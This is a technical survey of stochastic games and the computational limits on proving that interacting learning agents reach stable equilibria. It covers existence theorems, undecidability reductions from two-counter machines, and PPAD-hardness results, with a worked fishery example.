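# Computational limits on guaranteeing stable outcomes among interacting learning agents

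## Stochastic games, equilibria and the four questions behind a guarantee

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of several agents acting over many steps in a shared environment. Their actions, together with chance, determine what each agent earns and what situation they all face next. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and it is now the standard description of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error at the same time. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own. Game theorists have proved that equilibria exist in wide classes of games. Computer scientists have since proved that no algorithm can answer some questions about equilibria, that finding an equilibrium is probably infeasible in general, and that learning agents need not reach one. These results limit what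 a developer or regulator can promise about a population of learning agents.

### Why anyone wants a guarantee

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume was almost eight times that of the day before. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances but did not cause it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treat the episode as one of the best-known historical cases of "destabilising dynamics", in which systems that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops, cycles or chaos. Their concern about newer systems is partly an extrapolation, because most of the research they draw on concerns small, abstract games, and as of February 2025 they knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier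 AI systems.

Official bodies took up the concern in 2026. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown simply by responding in the same way to the same signal, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). By November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was examining what happens when agents at different institutions interact, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for managing AI agents, including "multi-agent stability", which means resilience against failures caused by the interaction between agents rather than by any single agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues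 (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, add that such failures can be beyond any one organisation's control.

Most proposed remedies are engineering measures, such as testing agents together, isolating them and limiting the damage from a single fault, whereas game theory offers proof. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) uses a hydroelectric dam to explain the appeal of this approach. A controller trained on data can give only a statistical guarantee, because any dataset covers only part of the world, but a dam must avoid a flood whatever the weather. An electricity grid with many producers and consumers also needs an equilibrium, here a protocol under which no dam operator profits by generating power that nobody requested.

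Hammond and colleagues doubt that equilibria fully describe how adaptive agents behave. They call the notion static and prefer to treat the agents as a dynamical system, in which the strategies are the variables and the learning algorithms determine how they change. An equilibrium is then a fixed point of the system, but its definition does not ensure that the system ever reaches it. The objection is sound, and it is one reason to break "the agents will settle down" into several separate claims, which requires a precise model.

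### The model

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, define a discounted stochastic game by the following ingredients:

- a finite set of states
- for each agent i, a finite set of actions; a joint action **a** lists one action per agent
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, **a**), the chance that the next state is s′ after joint action **a** in state s
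- for each agent, a reward r_i(s, **a**) between −1 and 1
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, by which each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward
- a probability distribution over the starting state.

At every step the agents observe the state, act, collect their rewards and move to the next state. The value of the game to agent i from state s is its expected discounted reward:

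V_i(s) = (1 − γ) · E[ r_i(s₁, **a**₁) + γ r_i(s₂, **a**₂) + γ² r_i(s₃, **a**₃) + … ], with s₁ = s.

The factor (1 − γ) keeps values on the same scale as rewards. With a single agent, the model reduces to a Markov decision process, the setting of ordinary reinforcement learning. With a single state and a single step, it reduces to a normal-form game, a table of payoffs.

A stochastic game can be turn-based, with one agent choosing at each state, or concurrent, with several choosing at once. Payoffs need not be discounted. A limit-average payoff is the average reward per step over an infinite run, and in many games from computer science an agent either wins or loses, depending on which states the play visits.

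### An example: two agents and a fishery

Two agents share a fish stock that is either Full or Depleted. When the stock is Full, the agents simultaneously each choose a light catch worth 0.5 or a heavy catch worth 1. If both fish lightly, the stock stays Full. If only one fishes heavily, the stock becomes Depleted with probability 0.75, and if both do, it becomes Depleted for certain. When the stock is Depleted, the agents can only wait and earn nothing, and the stock recovers with probability 0.25 at each step. The discount factor is 0.8.

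Write V for an agent's value in Full and W for its value in Depleted. Then W = 0.8 × (0.25V + 0.75W), which gives W = V/2. If both agents always fish heavily, V = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × V/2, so V is one third. The same calculation for the other combinations gives the value to an agent, starting from Full, of sticking to one kind of catch:

| | Other agent always light | Other agent always heavy |
|---|---|---|
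| Agent always light | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Agent always heavy | 0.40 | 0.33 |

### Strategies and equilibria

A strategy, or policy, is a rule that gives an agent's action, possibly random, after each history of play. Strategies differ in how much of that history they use. "Fish lightly whenever the stock is Full" is a stationary strategy, since it depends only on the current state. "Fish lightly until the other agent fishes heavily, then fish heavily for ever" is a finite-memory strategy, since it needs only one bit of memory. "Fish heavily whenever the other agent's past heavy catches outnumber one's own" requires a general history-dependent strategy, since the tally can grow without limit. Daskalakis and colleagues call a strategy nonstationary Markov if it depends only on the current state and the step number. A strategy of any of these kinds is pure if it never randomises.

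A trained network with fixed weights that reads only the current state plays a stationary strategy, and an agent with a bounded store of notes plays a finite-memory one. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, point out that the choice of strategy type often makes no difference when two agents have exactly opposed interests, but that each type leads to a different mathematical problem when several agents have their own goals.

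A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, such that no agent gains by changing its own alone. The fishery has three in stationary strategies. In the first, both agents fish lightly, and an agent that switches lowers its payoff from 0.50 to 0.40. In the second, both fish heavily, and switching lowers an agent's payoff from 0.33 to 0.20. In the third, each agent fishes heavily with probability one fifth whenever the stock is Full, and each receives about 0.38. Comparing two entries in a column of the table is enough to check the first two, because an agent whose opponents play stationary strategies faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where, as Daskalakis and colleagues note, some deterministic stationary response is as good as any history-dependent one.

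An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Suppose that a single heavy catch depleted the stock with probability 0.45 instead of 0.75. An agent that always fished heavily while its partner fished lightly would then earn about 0.53, so permanent light fishing would no longer be a Nash equilibrium, though it would remain an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.03. If both agents instead use the one-bit strategy described above, the first heavy catch triggers permanent heavy fishing, and the agent that makes it can expect only about 0.41 from that point on, so light fishing is again an exact equilibrium.

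A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a joint distribution over actions such that no agent gains by committing in advance to ignore it and play something else. In the original fishery, suppose a public coin is tossed each time the stock is Full, and both agents fish lightly on heads and heavily on tails. Each agent gets 0.375 by following the coin. An agent that ignores it can get at most 0.364, because its partner still fishes heavily half the time, regardless of what the agent does. This arrangement is therefore a CCE, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because the coin correlates the agents' choices. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE in which the agents randomise independently, so CCE is the weaker requirement. Learning agents also reach it more readily. In a repeated normal-form game, if each agent's average regret (its shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight) goes to zero,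 the agents' average play approaches the set of CCEs.

### Four questions

"These agents will reach a stable outcome" bundles together four claims, each with its own theorems:

1. Does the game have an equilibrium at all?
2. Does it have one with acceptable payoffs?
3. Can an algorithm find one in a reasonable time?
4. Will learning agents arrive at one?

The fishery has three equilibria, so the answer to the existence question is yes. Mutual restraint is one of them, but so is mutual heavy fishing, which leaves each agent a third poorer. A stable outcome is therefore not necessarily a desirable one. Similarly, agents that all sell because the others are selling may be in equilibrium.

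The formal version of the question about acceptable payoffs is the constrained existence problem, which is to decide, given a game and a range of payoffs for each agent, whether some equilibrium has payoffs in those ranges. If a regulator of the fishery required at least 0.45 for each agent, only mutual restraint would qualify of the three stationary equilibria. An algorithm that returns any equilibrium it finds does not guarantee acceptable payoffs. Ummels and Wojtczak observed that an earlier published method for games with win-or-lose objectives could return an equilibrium in which every agent loses with probability 1, even when the game had another in which every agent wins with probability 1.

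Computation was easy in the fishery because there were only two agents, two choices and one state. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions at a single state. But hardness proofs also cover games with two agents, so size is only part of the difficulty.

One possible learning rule has both agents switch simultaneously, after each long run of play, to the best response to what the other has just been doing. If one starts by fishing lightly and the other heavily, each agent's best response is to match the other's previous behavior, so they swap roles after every run and never settle. The game has three stationary equilibria that can be computed by hand, but this learning rule reaches none of them from this start. Other rules would do better, so claims about learning need to specify the rule.

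Limits on computing equilibria also limit learning. If a learning rule always reached an equilibrium quickly, and each update took little computation, then simulating the learners would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria. A proof that no such algorithm exists therefore rules out every such learning rule. The converse does not hold, because agents may fail to reach an equilibrium even when a central algorithm could find one quickly.

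### What the existence theorems establish

The existence question is fully settled for discounted games. Shapley proved that every two-player zero-sum discounted game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss, has a value, meaning a payoff that one agent can guarantee and the other can prevent it from exceeding. In the early 1960s Fink and Takahashi proved that every discounted game with finitely many agents, states and actions, zero-sum or not, has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies that remains an equilibrium whichever state play starts from. All these games therefore have CCEs too.

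The proof depends on a fixed-point theorem, which gives no fast method for finding the equilibrium. The theorem requires each agent's payoff to vary continuously with everyone's strategies. Discounted payoffs do, but limit-average payoffs do not. An agent that leaves a state with probability one in a million at each step will eventually leave, but if that probability drops to zero, the agent stays for ever. A tiny change in strategy can therefore change the long-run average completely.

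Turn-based games avoid the problem in a different way. Ummels and Wojtczak proved that every finite turn-based game with prefix-independent objectives has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, even when chance decides some of the moves. An objective is prefix-independent if adding or deleting a finite opening never changes whether the agent has met it, as with "return to the charging station infinitely often". The proof first assigns to each agent, at each state, the highest probability of winning that it can secure if all the others unite against it. Each agent then follows a pure strategy that secures at least this probability from every point onwards. If one agent departs from the plan, the others switch to a joint strategy that keeps its probability of winning no higher than what it could have secured anyway. The plan is therefore an equilibrium, because no agent can gain by departing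 from it.

This construction relies on threats that the agents might not want to carry out. Brice discusses such non-credible threats and the stricter notion of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. The turn-based theorem guarantees only a Nash equilibrium.

Concurrent games with limit-average payoffs are the least settled case. Some have no exact Nash equilibrium, so the natural target is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Vieille proved that one exists for every ε greater than zero when there are two agents. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) described the case of more than two agents as an important open question at the time. Vieille's theorem does not cover a large population of agents that act simultaneously and care about long-run averages.

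### Complexity classes and what a worst-case result asserts

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Here the input is a description of the game's states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Six terms recur in the results on equilibria.

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists usually consider a problem feasible if it is in P.

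NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For the constrained existence problem, the obvious certificate is the equilibrium itself, provided that it has a short description and an algorithm can check it quickly.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. It contains NP. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

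PPAD covers search problems whose solutions must exist because of a parity argument on graphs. The argument uses an enormous directed graph in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so it consists of separate paths and loops. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, which must exist. Following the arrows works but may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player payoff table is among the hardest problems in PPAD. NP-completeness is a poor fit for this problem because the answer to "is there an equilibrium?" is always yes.

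The existential theory of the reals, written ∃R, is the class of problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Equilibrium conditions often take this form. In the fishery, the probability of one fifth came from an equation that sets the values of a light and a heavy catch equal. With three or more agents, the solutions can be irrational, so they have no exact fractions that could serve as an NP certificate. ∃R lies between NP and PSPACE.

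A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly on every input, even with unlimited time. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. To prove another problem undecidable, one usually shows that an algorithm for it could be used to solve the halting problem.

All these kinds of hardness results concern the worst case, meaning that no algorithm within the stated limits handles every game in some class. They don't establish how hard a typical game is, or whether a particular game is hard at all. Undecidability results are unconditional, whereas a proof of NP-hardness or PPAD-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if those classes contain problems that can't be solved in polynomial time, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. Brice cautions that, in practice, people often use exponential-time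 algorithms even where polynomial-time ones exist, because the latter can be cumbersome to implement or very slow on small inputs.

How much a worst-case theorem matters to a developer therefore depends on what the developer is guaranteeing. A single family of bad games is enough to defeat a guarantee that covers any agents that might enter an open market, because that guarantee is a claim about every case. The same theorem may not apply to a narrower guarantee about one fixed set of agents in one known environment.

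## Proofs that no algorithm can decide whether an acceptable equilibrium exists

Ummels and Wojtczak proved that the constrained existence problem, deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium with acceptable payoffs, is undecidable. This holds even for turn-based games with ten players in which each player either wins or loses, and even when the only requirement is that one particular player wins with probability 1.

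Every game in Ummels and Wojtczak's proof has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies that, as they also showed, the players can carry out with finite memory. An algorithm can therefore find an equilibrium by listing combinations of pure finite-memory strategies and testing each in turn. But no algorithm can determine, for every game, whether there is an equilibrium in which player 0 is sure to win.

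### Turning a program into a game

The proof translates any computer program into a game that has the required equilibrium exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm for the constrained existence problem would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The programs run on a two-counter machine, which has a finite list of states and two counters that hold whole numbers from zero upwards. In each state, the machine does one of the following:

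- it adds one to a counter and moves to a specified state
- it checks a counter, moving to one state if the counter is at zero, and otherwise subtracting one and moving to a different state
- it halts.

A two-counter machine is very slow, but it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so the halting problem is undecidable for it too.

A counter can grow without limit, but the game has only finitely many positions, so the position alone cannot record the counter's value. Ummels and Wojtczak instead store the value in the players' strategies, representing a value of i by the probability 2^−i.

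Player 0 updates the counters, and player 1 chooses the branch whenever the machine checks a counter. The other eight players are monitors. Each round corresponds to one step of the machine and begins by giving some of the monitors a chance to quit. If none quits, a chance move sends the game to the first counter with probability 1/4, to the second counter with probability 1/4, and to the next round with probability 1/2.

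Once the game enters a counter, it ends there. Player 0 can either take an exit or toss a fair coin, and it faces the same choice again each time the coin comes up heads. Let c be the probability that player 0 reaches the exit. If the counter's value is i, player 0 should toss until it has seen i heads and then take the exit, which makes c equal to 2^−i. Player 0 wins at all of these endings, whatever the value of c, so the monitors have to give it an incentive to keep the counter correctly.

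### How the monitors enforce an exact update

Consider one counter and the two monitors on duty for it, A and B. From any round onwards, the game reaches an ending that belongs to this counter with total probability 1/2, and exactly one of the two monitors wins at each such ending, so their chances of winning add up to 1/2. A can quit for a payoff of 1/3, meaning a lottery that A wins one time in three, and B can quit for a payoff of 1/6. A therefore quits if its chance of winning is below 1/3, and B quits if its chance is below 1/6. Since the two chances add up to 1/2, both monitors stay only if A's is exactly 1/3 and B's is exactly 1/6. When either one quits, players 0 and 1 get nothing.

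Now suppose that the machine adds one to this counter between one round and the next. Let c be the probability that player 0 uses before the update and c′ the probability it uses afterwards. A's chance of winning within these two rounds is

¼ · (1 − c/4) + ⅛ · c′ = ¼ − c/16 + c′/8.

The first term applies when the game goes to the counter in the first round, where A wins with probability 1 − c/4. The second term covers the next round. The game reaches that round with probability 1/2 and then goes to this counter with probability 1/4, where A wins with probability c′.

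The game continues past both rounds with probability 1/4, and A is then on duty again with a chance of exactly 1/3. A's chance over the two rounds must therefore be 1/3 − (1/4 × 1/3) = 1/4. The expression above equals 1/4 only if c′ = c/2. Halving 2^−i gives 2^−(i+1), so the monitors stay only if player 0 has added exactly one to the counter.

For example, suppose the counter is at 3, so c is 1/8 and c′ should be 1/16. If player 0 forgets the update and leaves c′ at 1/8, A's chance of winning rises by 1/128 and B's falls by the same amount, so B quits. If player 0 adds two instead of one, c′ is 1/32, A's chance falls by 1/256, and A quits.

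The other steps of the machine work in the same way, with slightly different odds at the endings:

| What the machine does to the counter | What the monitors' indifference requires |
|---|---|
| Adds one | c′ = c/2 |
| Subtracts one | c′ = 2c |
| Finds it at zero | c′ = c = 1 |
| Leaves it alone | c′ = c |

These conditions also constrain player 1. If player 1 takes the "zero" branch when the counter is not at zero, c is less than 1 and the third condition fails. If it takes the "subtract" branch when the counter is at zero, c′ would have to be 2, which is not a probability. In both cases a monitor quits. Player 1 also cannot randomise between the branches, because its chance of winning would be at least 1/4 after one and at most 1/6 after the other.

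Each check spans two rounds, so each counter needs one pair of monitors for odd-numbered rounds and another for even-numbered rounds. There are ten players in all, eight of them monitors.

### Why the equilibrium exists exactly when the machine runs forever

If the machine runs forever, players 0 and 1 can follow its computation faithfully. Every monitor is then indifferent between staying and quitting, so none can gain by quitting. Player 1 cannot gain by departing from the computation, because a monitor would respond by quitting. The game ends at one of the counters with probability 1, and player 0 wins there. These strategies are pure and form the required equilibrium.

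Conversely, in any equilibrium where player 0 wins with probability 1, no monitor quits, so all the conditions in the table hold in every round. Both counters therefore start at zero, and the values stored in the strategies follow the machine's computation step by step. Player 0 would not win if the computation reached a halting state, so the machine must run forever.

Each round ends the game with probability 1/2, so play lasts two rounds on average. The infinite computation exists only in the players' plans for rounds they will almost certainly never reach. The chance of getting past fifty rounds is less than one in a quadrillion, but an exact Nash equilibrium still requires the counters to be correct in those rounds.

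### Why some yes-answers can never be confirmed

Some undecidable questions have a procedure that confirms every yes-answer but may run forever when the answer is no. For example, one can confirm that a machine halts by running it until it stops, but if it never halts, this method never reveals that. A set of problems is recursively enumerable if some procedure confirms every yes-answer in this way.

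No procedure can correctly confirm every case in which a machine runs forever. If one existed, running it alongside the machine would solve the halting problem, because either the machine would halt or the procedure would confirm that it never does. The required equilibrium exists exactly when the machine runs forever, so the constrained existence problem is not recursively enumerable either. Any search that examines candidate strategies and stops only at a correct one must therefore run forever on some games that do have an acceptable equilibrium.

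This limit also applies to mathematical proof, because a computer can list all the proofs in a formal system one by one. For any sound formal system, there is a game that has an acceptable equilibrium, but the system cannot prove that it does. A single game can also be as hard to settle as a mathematical conjecture. For example, a machine can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. The corresponding ten-player game has an equilibrium in which player 0 surely wins if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

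Whether a procedure can confirm every yes-answer or every no-answer depends on how payoffs are defined. Brice studied games without chance moves and found that the constrained existence problem is undecidable in energy games, where each player must keep a running balance from going negative, but that a procedure can confirm every yes-answer. With discounted payoffs, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, a procedure can confirm every no-answer. As of 2025, it was unknown whether an algorithm can fully decide the discounted problem, since it is at least as hard as an older unsolved problem about discounted sums.

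### Games in which the existence of any equilibrium is undecidable

Unlike these turn-based games, some concurrent games with limit-average payoffs have no Nash equilibrium at all, and a game with two players and two actions each is enough to show it. Bouyer, Markey and Stan (2014), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games*, present it as a game of "hide-or-run". A runner wants to get home, and a shooter has a single bullet. In each round, both choose at the same time:

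| | Shooter waits | Shooter fires |
|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | They play another round | Runner wins |
| Runner runs | Runner wins | Shooter wins |

The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If the runner hides and the shooter waits forever, both get 0.

The runner can get an expected payoff as close to 1 as it likes by running with a small enough probability δ in each round. If the shooter fires in some round, the runner is hiding with probability 1 − δ, so its expected payoff is (1 − δ) − δ = 1 − 2δ. If the shooter never fires, the runner eventually gets home. In any Nash equilibrium, the runner must therefore get exactly 1 and the shooter exactly −1, because if the runner got less, it could do better with a small enough δ.

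Ummels and Wojtczak show that this is impossible by considering two cases. In the first, the runner never runs while the game lasts. It can then win only if the shooter fires, but the shooter would do better to wait forever and get 0 instead of −1. In the second, there is a first round in which the runner runs with some positive probability p. The shooter can wait until that round and then fire, for an expected payoff of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is more than −1, so the shooter again has a reason to change its strategy.

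The cause is again a discontinuity in long-run payoffs, here between running with a tiny probability and never running. But an approximate equilibrium is easy to find. If the runner runs with probability 0.001 in each round and the shooter fires immediately, the runner could gain only 0.002 by hiding instead, and the shooter could gain nothing by changing strategy. According to Bouyer and colleagues, concurrent games with payoffs only at the end have ε-Nash equilibria in stationary strategies for every ε > 0.

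The example is also sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. Suppose the winner gets 2 and the loser 0, while endless hiding and waiting still yields 0. "Always hide" and "always fire" then form an equilibrium, because the runner has the highest possible payoff and the shooter gets 0 whatever it does. Bouyer and colleagues pointed this out to correct two earlier papers that had presented the modified game as having no equilibrium.

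Ummels and Wojtczak use a game without an equilibrium to turn the constrained question into an unconstrained one. They start from a main game where player 0 can get at most 0 and it is undecidable whether some equilibrium gives player 0 that much. They then add an opening move in which player 0 either enters the main game or receives exactly 0 and sends two other players into hide-or-run, which has no equilibrium. If the main game has an equilibrium that gives player 0 this maximum, player 0 has no reason to avoid it, so the combined game has an equilibrium too. If not, player 0 would rather choose hide-or-run, so the combined game has no equilibrium. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether a concurrent game has any Nash equilibrium, and again no procedure can confirm every case in which one exists.

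### Fewer players and other kinds of equilibrium

For concurrent games, Bouyer and colleagues reduced the number of players in the proof from ten to three, showing that the problem also arises in games with few players. Players 1 and 2 replace the eight monitors and share a fixed total of 8. The split between them, 4 + x for one and 4 − x for the other, encodes the machine's counters. One component of the game multiplies x by a small whole number, and another compares x with a list of known values to test a counter for zero. Because players 1 and 2 have exactly opposed interests, an error in the split always leaves one of them dissatisfied, and that player can end the game and leave player 0 with nothing.

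The same construction shows that no algorithm can decide whether a game has an equilibrium whose total payoff meets a given bound, which a regulator might find a more natural question. This follows because the three payoffs add up to at least 9 in some equilibrium exactly when player 0 can get its maximum of 1. Bouyer and colleagues left the two-player case open.

For turn-based games with chance moves, Ummels and Wojtczak needed only nine players when they restricted the question to pure strategies, because a single player can then do the work of players 0 and 1. Das, Krishna and colleagues (2015), in *On Pure Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, improved on that result. The main versions are as follows:

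| What no algorithm can decide | Kind of game | Players | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether player 0 surely wins in some equilibrium | Turn-based, with chance moves | 10 | Ummels and Wojtczak |
| The same, for pure strategies | Turn-based, with chance moves | 9, later fewer | Ummels and Wojtczak; Das and colleagues |
| The same, for finite-memory strategies | Turn-based, with chance moves | 14 | Ummels and Wojtczak |
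| Whether player 0 gets its maximum payoff in some equilibrium | Turn-based, no chance moves | 14 | Ummels and Wojtczak |
| The same | Concurrent, no chance moves | 3 | Bouyer and colleagues |
| Whether any equilibrium exists | Concurrent, no chance moves | 14, later 3 | Ummels and Wojtczak; Bouyer and colleagues |

Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) observe in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* that considering only processes that are certain to end does not avoid the problem, because the original ten-player game already ends with probability 1 whatever the players do.

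*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2009), an early version of the ten-player proof, extends the undecidability results to two stricter notions of equilibrium. *Subgame-perfect* equilibria rule out threats that a player would not want to carry out, and *secure* equilibria rule out situations where a player could harm another without lowering its own payoff.

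It is also undecidable whether a game has an equilibrium that withstands coalitions, which matters when one operator controls several agents or some agents are faulty. *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2016) considers strategies under which no k players can benefit by deviating together and no t players can harm the rest. A Nash equilibrium is the special case where k = 1 and t = 0, and its existence is undecidable for three players with limit-average payoffs, so the existence of these robust equilibria is undecidable there too. Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues proved that a related problem, whether a game has a pure equilibrium that satisfies a given logical specification, is also undecidable in general.

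### What the proof depends on

Exact indifference is essential to the ten-player proof. A monitor must quit if it could gain anything by doing so, whether 1/256 or a billionth of that. Ummels and Wojtczak isolate this requirement in a variant that gives every decision to a single controller and replaces the monitors with a fixed logical formula. The formula requires certain events to have a probability of exactly 1/3 at every step. Whether the controller can satisfy it is still undecidable. The difficulty therefore comes from having to satisfy an unlimited series of exact equations between probabilities, not from conflict between agents as such. In the game, the monitors' incentives impose those equations.

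The construction fails if the equilibrium only has to hold up to a small tolerance. The chance of getting past twenty rounds is less than one in a million, so the players' plans for later rounds can change any payoff by at most that much. If a machine runs for at least twenty steps, the players can follow it for that long and then do anything. This gives an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε equal to two millionths, in which player 0 wins with probability above 0.999999, whether the machine halts at the next step or runs forever. Henzinger and Thejaswini prove that a suitable approximate version of the constrained existence problem is decidable for every game that is certain to end, although their algorithm takes exponential time.

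Whether player 0 can win in equilibrium can depend on whether players have unlimited memory. Ummels and Wojtczak consider a machine that only adds one to its first counter, forever. They also introduce a player who moves first and can either end the game immediately, winning alone, or let it begin, in which case this player wins whenever player 0 does. With unlimited memory, there is an equilibrium in which both of them surely win. With finite memory, player 0 can produce only finitely many different probabilities, so it cannot produce the infinite sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The added player therefore prefers to end the game at once, so player 0 has no chance of winning in any finite-memory equilibrium.

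The problem remains undecidable when all strategies must have finite memory. To prove this, Ummels and Wojtczak adapt the construction by adding a third counter that must increase at every step and letting player 0 win if the machine halts. The players need only finite memory to follow the machine if it halts, but they need infinite memory to track the third counter if it runs forever. An acceptable finite-memory equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the machine halts, which is undecidable. For pure strategies, trying larger and larger memories will eventually find such an equilibrium if one exists, but there is no general way to tell when to stop searching. The problem becomes decidable only if the memory size is fixed in advance.

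The proof also needs randomness, which can come from either chance moves or the players. In the ten-player game, it can come entirely from chance moves, since the equilibrium uses pure strategies. For limit-average games, Ummels and Wojtczak remove the chance moves and have player 0 randomise instead, with extra monitors to enforce the correct probabilities. Suppose that player 0 should continue to the next round with probability 1/2 but actually does so with probability p. One of these monitors then has an expected payoff of 3 − 2p and can quit for 2, so it stays only if p is at most 1/2. Another has an expected payoff of 2p and can quit for 1, so it stays only if p is at least 1/2. To keep both monitors in the game, player 0 must therefore continue with probability exactly 1/2. If neither the environment nor the players can randomise, the problem is decidable.

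### What follows for agents with finite memory and limited precision

Real agents do not respond to a gain of one part in a quadrillion, and their designers could not measure one, so a developer may only need to know whether some strategies are stable to within a chosen tolerance. If the process is certain to end, an algorithm can in principle answer that question, so the undecidability theorems do not apply to it. The theorems are also worst-case results, so they do not show how hard a particular game is, and a developer who has already found an acceptable equilibrium in one game can ignore them.

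The theorems rule out a tool that could take a description of any multi-agent environment and correctly report whether it has an exact equilibrium with acceptable payoffs. More computing power or a more capable AI system would not help, since the limit applies to every algorithm. A workable tool would have to allow some tolerance or cover only a restricted class of games or strategies.

The problem remains undecidable when agents have finite memory with no stated limit, so the tool would need a specific limit, even though every real agent is a finite machine. Even with that limit, the result may be of little practical use, because the standard method for a fixed memory size combines every position of the game with every state of the memory, and a memory of b bits has 2^b states. An agent that keeps one kilobyte of notes has 2^8192 memory states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

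## Proofs that equilibria known to exist are hard to find

Every discounted game has a stationary Nash equilibrium. Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy because it only requires solving one Markov decision process per agent, but finding one appears to be much harder. The main evidence is a set of proofs that finding one is PPAD-hard. Some of these proofs apply even to games where two agents take turns, the distant future is heavily discounted, and an approximate equilibrium is enough.

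### Following a line through an enormous graph

The standard PPAD problem is End-of-the-Line. Its input is a pair of short programs that describe a graph too large to write down, with 2^n nodes, each labelled by n bits. The first program computes a node's successor and the second its predecessor. An arrow runs from x to y if the first program returns y when given x and the second returns x when given y. The node labelled with all zeros has an arrow out but none in, and the task is to find another node with only one arrow.

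The line from the all-zeros node must end somewhere, because the graph is finite and the line can't return to an earlier node without giving that node one incoming arrow too many. But with 100-bit labels, the line could pass through about 10^30 nodes, and a computer that followed a billion arrows a second could take 40 trillion years to reach the end. An algorithm could look for a shortcut by analysing the two programs, but nobody has found a shortcut that always works.

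Equilibria fit this pattern because of how mathematicians prove fixed-point theorems. Suppose each combination of strategies is a point in a triangle. Mathematicians cut the triangle into tiny ones and color each corner red, blue or green according to the direction in which the agents would want to adjust their strategies there. A tiny triangle with all three colors is close to an equilibrium, because the desired adjustments at its corners conflict and must therefore be small. An edge with one red end and one blue end is called a door. A tiny triangle has at most two doors, and it has exactly one only if its corners have all three colors, so walking from door to door traces a line. The coloring rule gives the outer boundary an odd number of doors, so at least one line that enters from outside must end inside, at an approximate equilibrium. The number of tiny triangles grows exponentially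 with the number of digits of precision.

This argument shows that finding an approximate equilibrium is no harder than End-of-the-Line. A PPAD-hardness proof goes in the opposite direction by translating any End-of-the-Line graph into a game whose equilibria reveal the end of a line. A fast algorithm for finding equilibria could then be used to solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

### One-shot games

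*On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) summarises earlier results on games given as payoff tables. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and Chen, Deng and Teng, showed that finding an exact Nash equilibrium with two agents is PPAD-complete. With more agents, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete when ε shrinks polynomially as the game grows.

Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact equilibrium among three or more agents is complete for a class called FIXP, which covers fixed points of functions built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. They also showed that FIXP reduces to PPAD if the functions may multiply only by constants. With two agents, each agent's expected payoff from an action depends linearly on the other's probabilities, so some equilibrium has only rational probabilities. A third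 agent introduces products of two unknown probabilities, so solutions can be irrational.

These results also apply to concurrent stochastic games, because a payoff table repeated forever is a stochastic game with a single state. They left open whether finding stationary equilibria was even harder than solving PPAD problems, and whether equilibria in turn-based games were easy to find.

### Stationary equilibria in discounted games

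Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium to within a polynomially small error is in PPAD, so having many states does not put the problem in a harder class.

This was not obvious, because an agent's payoff in a stochastic game does not vary linearly with its own strategy. In the fishery, suppose that one agent always fishes lightly and the other fishes heavily with probability p. The second agent's value is then

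V = (0.1 + 0.1p) / (0.2 + 0.3p).

This value falls from 0.50 at p = 0 to 0.40 at p = 1, but at p = ½ it is 0.43, whereas a straight line would give 0.45. Curved payoffs can make equilibria harder to find than anything in PPAD. Jin and colleagues showed that the curves in these games are mild. If an agent shifts its probabilities at a single state, its value only rises or only falls, at a rate bounded above and below. They could therefore treat each state as having its own agent and use methods designed for linear payoffs.

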